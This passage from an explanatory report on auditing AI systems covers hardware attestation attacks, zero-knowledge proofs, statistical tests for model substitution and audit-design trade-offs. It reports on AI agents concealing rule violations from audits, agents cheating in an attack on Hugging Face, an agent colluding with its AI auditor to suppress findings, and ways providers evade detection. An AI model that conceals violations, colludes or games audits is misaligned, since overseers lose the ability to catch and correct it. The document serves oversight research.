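*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious attack for auditors. The researchers obtained a signing key from a fully updated Intel server with trusted status. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for any code. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads with no protection, in part by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer.

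The manufacturers do not dispute the results. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to SecurityWeek, both companies responded the same way to Battering RAM, and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix that weakness.

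This position is reasonable for the usual customer, a business that rents a server and trusts the cloud company to guard the building. It is much less reassuring in an audit, because the audited company may own the building. Intel (2025) advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how the machine is physically protected, and notes that owners can show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors in known locations. If the audited company owns its servers, an auditor could ask it to run the audited system in somebody else's data centre.

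Some attacks do not require anyone to open the machine. Tom's Hardware describes one called Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud host forges AMD attestation reports by changing the firmware that starts the server. This attack is within the scope of AMD's threat model, which treats that firmware as untrusted. Attestation reports usually cover some of the machine's firmware, so an auditor can at least reject versions with known flaws.

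### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company can also prove which model gave an answer without asking anyone to trust its hardware. It first publishes *c*, a hash of the model's weights. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, it then proves this statement:

"I know weights *W* such that H(*W*) = *c* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*."

Here *f* is the published procedure for running the model. The auditor knows *c*, *x*, *y* and *f*, but not the weights. To make the proof, the company's software turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and shows cryptographically that the company has numbers that satisfy all of them. If the company used different weights, it has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

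The proof reveals nothing about the model's weights beyond what the input and answer already reveal. If a model had a single weight *w* and multiplied every input by it, anyone who saw an input of 3 and an answer of 12 could work out that *w* is 4. But one answer from a model with billions of weights reveals very little about them.

Even a perfect proof leaves two gaps. First, the hash *c* is useful to an auditor only if somebody has tested the model it identifies, so the company has to use the same *c* in the audit and for its customers. Second, language models choose their words partly at random, so a company could generate ten answers, pick the most flattering and truthfully prove that its model produced it. To prevent this, the company has to fix the random numbers before it sees the question.

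Proofs can cover training and fairness as well as single answers. Godinot and colleagues trace this work from a 2023 method for proving that a developer trained a decision tree fairly, through ZkAudit's 2024 proofs about training data, to 2025 certificates that verify fairness on the data a system receives in use.

As with proofs of training, the main obstacle is computing time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image classifier. Methods have improved since then, but recent assessments are still discouraging for large models. Cai and colleagues called the overhead substantial in 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described one such method as orders of magnitude slower than their own, and Jin and colleagues called the proofs prohibitive in 2026. These are judgements rather than measurements,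 so it remains unclear how much computing time it would take to prove an answer from a leading commercial model.

An auditor can reduce the proving time by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The company would commit to every answer as it gave it, and the auditor would later choose some at random for the company to prove. If another model had produced 10% of the answers, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one that the company could not prove. Proving 30 answers would take about 20 hours, at 41 minutes each.

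### Comparing answers from outside

Without any cooperation, an auditor can collect answers from the company's interface and compare them with answers from a copy of the model that they trust. The wording of single answers varies by chance, so the auditor has to compare whole sets. Gao and colleagues do this by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. If *S* is the average count for pairs of answers, the distance between the interface and the reference copy is

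*D* = *S*(interface, interface) + *S*(reference, reference) − 2 *S*(interface, reference)

An auditor can compare answers from the interface with answers from the reference by calculating a statistic, *D*. Leaving out a scaling factor, *D* is the average number of places in which two answers from the interface match, plus the same average for two answers from the reference, minus twice the average for one answer from each. If all three averages are 12, *D* is zero. If answers from different sources match in only 9 places on average, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. To find out whether this could be chance, the auditor can mix the two sets, split them at random many times and see how often *D* is at least as large.

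With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It usually detected fine-tuning after just 42 training steps. It almost always detected when researchers substituted an unrelated model, but it detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

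In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models, run by nine companies. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven interfaces differed from the weights Meta had published, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. One of Perplexity's models differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's interfaces passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and they state that no company saw the results before publication.

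A difference does not show that a company deceived anyone, because the company may have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in how its software picks words. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that could change the answers, so most customers could not have known.

### Allowing for numerical noise

The small numerical differences that make a training run hard to repeat also affect a model's answers. Cai and colleagues set two open models to choose the most likely token every time, which should remove all randomness. Across 100 prompts, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines. An auditor who treated every mismatch as a sign that a company had substituted another model would accuse honest companies.

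Gao and colleagues allowed for some of this by using two references, one at full precision and one at half precision, a common and generally accepted setting. They flagged an interface only if it differed from both. This reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. An auditor could also include several trusted services among the references to see how much legitimate services differ from each other.

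Some services let customers see the probability the model gave to each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, since even quantisation changes them. But they also vary a little between types of GPU, and a company can avoid being checked this way by no longer providing them.

### Substitutions that escape detection

Cai and colleagues tested how a dishonest company might get past outside checks. The most successful methods involved making small changes or using the real model some of the time.

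| What the company does | How the auditor checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantises the model | Software trained to recognise each model's style | About 50% correct, no better than guessing |
| Quantises a small model | The test by Gao and colleagues | Detected in less than 20% of trials |
| Uses a quantised model for 20% of answers | The same test | Detected about as often as an honest company triggers a false alarm |
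| Quantises the model or uses a smaller one from the same family | Asking the model what it is | It can usually name its family, but not its size or precision |
| Uses the real model only for questions it recognises as tests | Published benchmarks | The company passes |

The second result is much worse than the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported for a similar test. Their figure also covers watermarking and heavier quantisation, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor should measure how well the test detects the substitution they suspect before relying on a pass.

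The third result follows from the definition of *D*. If a share *s* of the answers comes from another model, *D* falls to *s*² times its value for a full substitution. If one answer in five is substituted, *D* is only 4% of that value, and chance variation easily hides it. The auditor therefore needs far more samples to detect a partial substitution than a full one.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a method for checking whether relays, services that pass customers' requests on to model companies, use the models they claim to. The method builds a fingerprint of each claimed model and estimates what share of the answers came from a substitute. Its benchmark includes 16 models from ten families.

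Auditors can also use several tests together. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. The statistical test by Gao and colleagues and a separate fingerprinting method both indicated that the models one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. The paper cautions that passing the statistical test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

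To make a test harder to recognise, an auditor can send new questions from ordinary customer accounts or use a hidden audit set.

Anyone can download Llama's weights to use as a reference copy, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model such as GPT-5, so closed models are harder to verify. An auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, or the developer's answers this month with last month's, but neither comparison shows whether the developer's own interface serves the model it described to a regulator.

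### How the three methods compare

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company has to do | Run the system in enclaves and let the auditor inspect the measured code | Commit to the weights and compute proofs | Nothing beyond its normal service |
| What the auditor has to trust | The hardware's manufacturer and the machine's physical security | The cryptography and the published procedure | The reference answers, and that the company does not recognise the test |
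| Cost | 3 to 15% less output on one GPU | Still prohibitive for large models | Less than $1 per interface in 2024 |
| Strongest adversary it stops | An operator who can change any software outside the enclave but cannot attack the hardware | An operator who also controls the hardware | A company that switches most answers to a clearly different model |
| What can still escape | Physical attacks, false inputs, activity outside the enclave | False inputs, answers without a proof | Slight quantisation, occasional substitution, special treatment of tests |

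Attestation and statistical tests can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An attested copy of a closed model could supply the reference answers that an outside auditor otherwise lacks. Comparing these statistically with answers from an ordinary customer account might reveal that the company sends some customers to a different model outside the enclave.

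## Choosing an audit design for infrastructure an adversary controls

Each check on AI records stops only some adversaries, so auditors usually have to combine several. The table below takes one typical deception for each adversary and assumes that each design works as intended, which means that the sealed log has an honest outside witness and the second record covers every route and is out of the adversary's reach. Hidden queries are secret test questions sent to the live system. For a validated sample, the auditor picks records at random and confirms them with the people concerned or the original documents. Source snapshots are dated copies of what the system read, kept by an outsider.

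| Deception | Sealed log | Second record | Hidden queries | Validated sample | Source snapshots | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves an action out of its log | Misses | Detects | By chance | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| The operator changes old log entries | Detects | Detects | By chance | By chance | Misses | Detects |
| The model provider answers with a different model | Misses | Misses | By chance | Misses | Misses | Detects |
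| A data supplier sells wrong personal data | Misses | Misses | Misses | By chance | Misses | Misses |
| An outsider plants a false web page | Misses | Misses | By chance | By chance | By chance | Misses |
| The hardware maker vouches for the wrong code | Misses | By chance | By chance | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The probability of catching an error by chance depends on how common errors are. If 5% of a broker's records are wrong, an auditor who validates 60 records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 6%. No design reliably catches any of the last three deceptions.

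Hidden queries also have a theoretical limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model can imitate a harmless one perfectly if it can make every distinction its evaluator makes. Harder questions elicit different behavior without helping the evaluator make finer distinctions. An auditor who suspects that a model can do this needs evidence other than its answers.

Operators can mislead an auditor without falsifying any record. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists several ways to do this: reporting bad outcomes late, letting figures drift within the range of normal noise, and choosing the most flattering of several possible definitions of a measure. The auditor can prevent some of this by fixing deadlines and definitions before monitoring starts.

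### When two checks fail for the same reason

Suppose an AI agent misses 10% of the faulty invoices it reads, and an AI auditor that rereads them also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the faulty invoices get past both. But hidden text in a supplier's note that fools the agent may well fool the auditor too.

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single cause makes several components fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. AI systems used as auditors may be even more prone to this problem, because they can share a model and tools with the system they are checking.

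The engineers' formula starts with γ, the probability that something the two reviewers share makes both of them miss a fault. If that does not happen, each misses the fault independently with probability *q*. Then

- one reviewer misses the fault with probability *p* = γ + (1 − γ)*q*
- both miss it with probability γ + (1 − γ)*q*²

The ratio β = γ/*p*, called the beta factor, is the share of a reviewer's misses that come from a common cause. For an auditor with the same model, tools and hosting as the audited agent, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that β is 0.9. With *p* = 0.10, this makes γ 0.09 and *q* about 0.011, so both miss a fault with probability

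0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901

Out of 1,000 faulty invoices, the agent misses 100, and the auditor misses about 90 of those 100. Under this model, 9% of the faults go undetected no matter how many auditors of the same kind check them.

Nobody has measured β for real AI auditors. The best available evidence is a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would, which implies a β of up to about 0.46. However, the judges were scoring AI-written text, which is a different task from auditing. For comparison, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives expected values of 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems designed to differ from each other.

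It is also unclear whether adding reviewers stops helping at some point. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, showed that the judges' results fit equally well if some faults are just harder to spot than others. Nine reviewers would all miss a fault 4.6% of the time if there is a limit to what adding reviewers can do, but 0.9% of the time if faults only differ in difficulty. Only tests with three or more reviewers can distinguish the two explanations.

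An auditor can avoid sharing a model with the agent by using an ordinary rule-based program, but the program may still share the agent's source of data. If both read invoices through software that cuts off long files, neither will receive the last page of a long invoice.

### Three axes and a weakest link

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on three axes, each from 0 to 3. One is the evidence scale, and the other two concern the auditor.

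| Grade | Who controls and pays the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but a different model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires | At most a cloud service |
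| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component and no data path |

If a company will not disclose which model its system uses, the audit can score at most 1 on shared components. AI systems may gather evidence, but a named person must issue the final opinion.

The weakest-link rule gives the whole audit its lowest individual grade, because an adversary who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control may sign anything, an auditor with the same model misses the same faults, and falsified evidence can support any conclusion.

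### Seven audits of one procurement agent

To show what the grades imply, Ghanem and Al-Bander apply them to a procurement agent that checks whether orders, invoices and delivery records match, and flags exceptions. They consider four faults:

- **Hidden text:** a note from a supplier makes the agent suppress an exception.
- **Duplicate invoice:** a supplier's invoice arrives again with a different payee.
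- **Rewritten log:** an operator changes the list of exceptions afterwards.
- **Coordination:** the agent and an AI auditor secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

The table gives the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed. The researchers calculated these figures from values they chose, rather than measuring them in real audits. Those values include the beta factors and the chance that an auditor reports what it finds, which is 60% for an internal team, 90% for a firm the company hires and 100% for an auditor appointed by a third party.

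| Audit | Hidden text | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal, same model family, provider logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Regulator-appointed, different components, provider logs | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
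| Internal, different components, attested records | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| External firm, different components, attested records | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 83.7% |
| Regulator-appointed, different components, attested records | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 93.0% |

For the first internal audit, an AI auditor with a β of 0.9 catches 9.9% of the faults the agent missed, and the team reports 60% of those, so 5.9% of the missed faults are reported. That figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% if β is anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95 and the team reports 40 to 80% of its findings. The zeros come from an assumption that ordinary provider logs would never reveal a rewritten log or secret coordination, so they do not depend on β or the reporting rate.

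The 83.7% average also depends on the assumption that combining several vendors' models with a rule-based program reduces β to 0.05 even for faults that the program cannot check. If β stays at 0.46 for those faults, the audit catches only 45.8% of them and the average drops to about 68%.

Surprisingly, an internal team with different components and attested records does better in these results than an external firm that uses the company's own model. I would not rely on this when management is under suspicion, because the internal team may then report much less than 60% of what it finds.

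 If it reported only one finding in ten, its worst result would be 8.6%, slightly below the external firm's 8.9%.

The model leaves out anything the human auditors find for themselves, as well as false alarms, which can make a sensitive audit unworkable. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When people with little time have to review every flag, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

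### How well the weakest-link rule works

For each of the 64 possible combinations of the three grades, Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the lowest grade with how the audit did on the fault it was worst at finding. With both on a common scale, this weakest-link rule overrated the audit in 26.6% of combinations and underrated it in 23.4%. Averaging the three grades overrated the audit in 92.2%, so it is a bad way to combine them. Multiplying the grades overrated the audit less often than the weakest-link rule did, at 15.6%, but underrated it more often, at 34.4%.

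The rule can also give the same grade to audits that perform very differently. The regulator-appointed audit with provider logs and the internal audit with attested records both get grade 1, but the first finds nothing on its worst fault, while the second finds 51.6% on its own worst fault. A reader therefore needs all three grades.

Fixed minimums cause a similar problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander tentatively suggest grade 2 on every axis as a placeholder minimum for high-risk systems, but an audit that just meets this minimum finds 45.8% of its worst faults, a smaller share than the internal audit that fails to meet it. Nobody has shown that a grade of 2 for independence and a grade of 2 for evidence offer similar protection.

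None of the four faults requires attested records to detect, since witnessed logs are enough to expose a rewritten log. If the list also included records that the provider fabricated before sealing them, every audit without attestation would score zero on its worst fault. The choice of design therefore depends heavily on whether the auditor considers the provider capable of such fabrication.

### The AI Assurance Levels

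*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes another scale, for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The paper accompanied the January launch of AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main access and evidence | What can still escape |
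|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Interface access to several versions of a system, some internal documents and interviews | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, incident records and wider interviews | Sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment and problems outside the samples |
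| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and detailed logs, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, surprise inspections and several independent teams | New evasion techniques and unknown flaws in established cryptography |

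At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the models they examined are the ones customers use, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they should catch most concealment. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced company that takes every opportunity to cheat.

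In an AAL-4 audit, auditors would supplement attestation by dismantling samples of hardware to look for tampering, attacking their own verification methods and offering rewards to employees who report hidden computing. These extra checks are sensible given the physical attacks on enclaves. AAL-4's exception for unknown cryptographic flaws matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI have found such flaws.

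In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in confidentiality procedures and standard methods. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible then, but thought AAL-3 might be achievable by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if investment began soon. Much of the technology for these upper levels is still under development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed attested hardware, cryptographic proofs and other ways to verify systems without full access.

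No published audit appears to carry an AAL label. Brundage and colleagues consider some recent assessments to be at AAL-1, and Fortune (2026) compared that level to external evaluations that AI companies already use. The METR and Redwood investigation does not fit the scale well. Its interviews and incident records resemble AAL-2, but it lasted six days and OpenAI limited its scope. AVERI does not aim to become a regular auditor, though *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot audits.

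The verification company that graded its own web register on the three-axis scale gave itself a 2 for independence and a 2 for evidence, but it acknowledges that a self-awarded grade is only grade-0 evidence.

### Cost, secrecy and the auditor's own interests

Audits can have problems besides their price. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) uses the METR and Redwood investigation to illustrate one.

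The investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit on the text its models would process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. An auditor who depends on the audited company for computing power can run out if the company declines to provide more, so a contract should guarantee the amount in advance.

The rapid pace of AI development adds to the expense of auditing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, which is reasonable but means paying for repeated work.

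Enclaves can protect both a company's secrets and an auditor's test questions, at least on a small scale. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a more recent evaluation in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

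Independence is harder to arrange. Most outside auditors of algorithms take payment from the company they audit, which AAL-3 would forbid. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and discloses running a firm that sells AI assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body for auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Several of their co-authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, and so have an interest in how this market develops.

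Publicly funded auditors can still have conflicts of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that US government evaluators have good reason to look for models that favour their developers or foreign powers, but no incentive to look for hidden objectives that favour the executive branch. This is a fair objection to giving every regulator's auditor the top grade for independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

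### When more audits lead to better concealment

An audit can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models an agent that decides whether to break a rule and how much effort to spend hiding it. The agent's provider chooses how often to audit and how large a penalty to write into the agent's training objective.

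Suppose, for example, that an agent loses 100 points if an audit catches it in a violation. An audit always detects an open violation. The agent can give up 6 points to conceal the violation, which reduces the chance that an audit detects it to 10%.

| | Audits of 5% of tasks | Audits of 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 5 points | 20 points |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 6.5 points | 8 points |
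| Cheaper choice for an agent that breaks the rule | Open | Concealed |
| Gain needed to make a violation worthwhile | More than 5 points | More than 8 points |
| Chance of catching a violation | 5% | 2% |

Quadrupling the number of audits deters the violations worth between 5 and 8 points. But agents start concealing the remaining violations, and the chance of catching each one drops by more than half. An auditor who detects fewer violations could therefore easily overestimate the improvement.

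Gans and Holden prove that rare audits can still deter every type of agent if some evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. In the example, raising the penalty to 10,000 points leaves an agent that conceals a violation 56 points worse off on average, even if only 5% of tasks are audited.

If concealment erased the evidence completely, a violation would mean a loss of 6 points regardless of the size of the penalty or the frequency of audits. This is a strong argument for spending money on witnesses and second records before increasing the number of audits.

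An agent that finds out in advance which tasks the auditor will check can break the rule only on the others. If the agent must give up 4 points to find out and a violation gains it 10, this is worthwhile unless audits cover at least 60% of tasks, and a larger penalty makes no difference. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the tasks at random after the agent has finished them.

Gans and Holden apply their results to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Stopping earned those agents nothing, and the worst penalty they expected was losing credit for a task they often could not solve honestly. Cheating was therefore never worse than stopping. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, so better logs would not have removed the incentive to cheat. The provider could have used larger penalties, or given agents some credit for stopping when a task had no permitted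 solution.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result about training. Its model predicts that penalties for detected cheating can lead an agent to hide its cheating on tasks it doubts it can solve, unless the monitor rarely misses hidden cheating. The number of flagged cases can then fall, so the developer may think the problem is fixed.

These are theoretical models, and a trained agent may not respond to penalties as they assume. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty in the training objective does not necessarily change which action an agent prefers. Their results on large penalties also apply less well to companies, because a regulator cannot rewrite a company's objectives and a company can pay only a limited amount.

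### Choosing a design for a hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital group uses an agent like the procurement agent above to approve invoices under €10,000. The board hires an outside firm to check whether every payment the agent approved in one month matched an order and a delivery, and went to the supplier's registered bank account. The board mainly worries about dishonest suppliers, mistakes by the agent and an administrator who might alter the logs.

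The auditor starts with payments because the hospital's bank keeps its own record of them. The bank sends the full list directly to the auditor, who looks up each payment in the agent's log. This is easier if every job has a reference number that appears in the records of all the companies involved, as an August article in Fortune (2026) suggests. The number links the records but does not show that anybody authorised the payment.

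The auditor next uses a rule-based program to compare payments with orders, deliveries and registered accounts. The program reads these records directly from the hospital's databases, since the agent's own connection might drop or shorten files. It should find duplicate invoices and changed bank details without relying on an AI model.

The program cannot check whether the goods on a delivery record arrived, so the auditor picks 60 deliveries at random and confirms them with the wards that should have received the goods. As with the broker's records, this gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false delivery if 5% are false.

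To test for hidden instructions, the auditor asks a cooperative supplier to send ten faulty invoices through the usual channel, with a bank employee ready to stop the payments. If the agent approves one in five such invoices, ten tests have an 89% chance of revealing the problem. The auditor also keeps copies of all the invoices and notes the agent read that month, so that someone can investigate any wrong approval.

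Before the month begins, the hospital arranges for a witness to receive the latest hash of the agent's log every hour. The audit's conclusion also depends on the order and delivery databases, so if those are ordinary records under the hospital's control, the audit still gets a 1 on the evidence scale rather than a 2. The hospital can fix this with little extra work by also sending hashes of those databases to the witness.

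Attestation is probably not worth using here. It would identify the agent's code, but the claim concerns payments, which the auditor can check without knowing what code approved them. Attestation would be worth using if the hospital claimed that a particular approved model had made every decision.

The design also depends on the board's suspicions being right. If the finance director is working with a supplier, they could create a false order, a false delivery record and a matching invoice, and the payment would pass the automated comparison. The delivery sample might expose the fraud, but only by chance. If the board suspects such collusion, it should have an auditor whom the director neither chooses nor pays check every delivery from that supplier.
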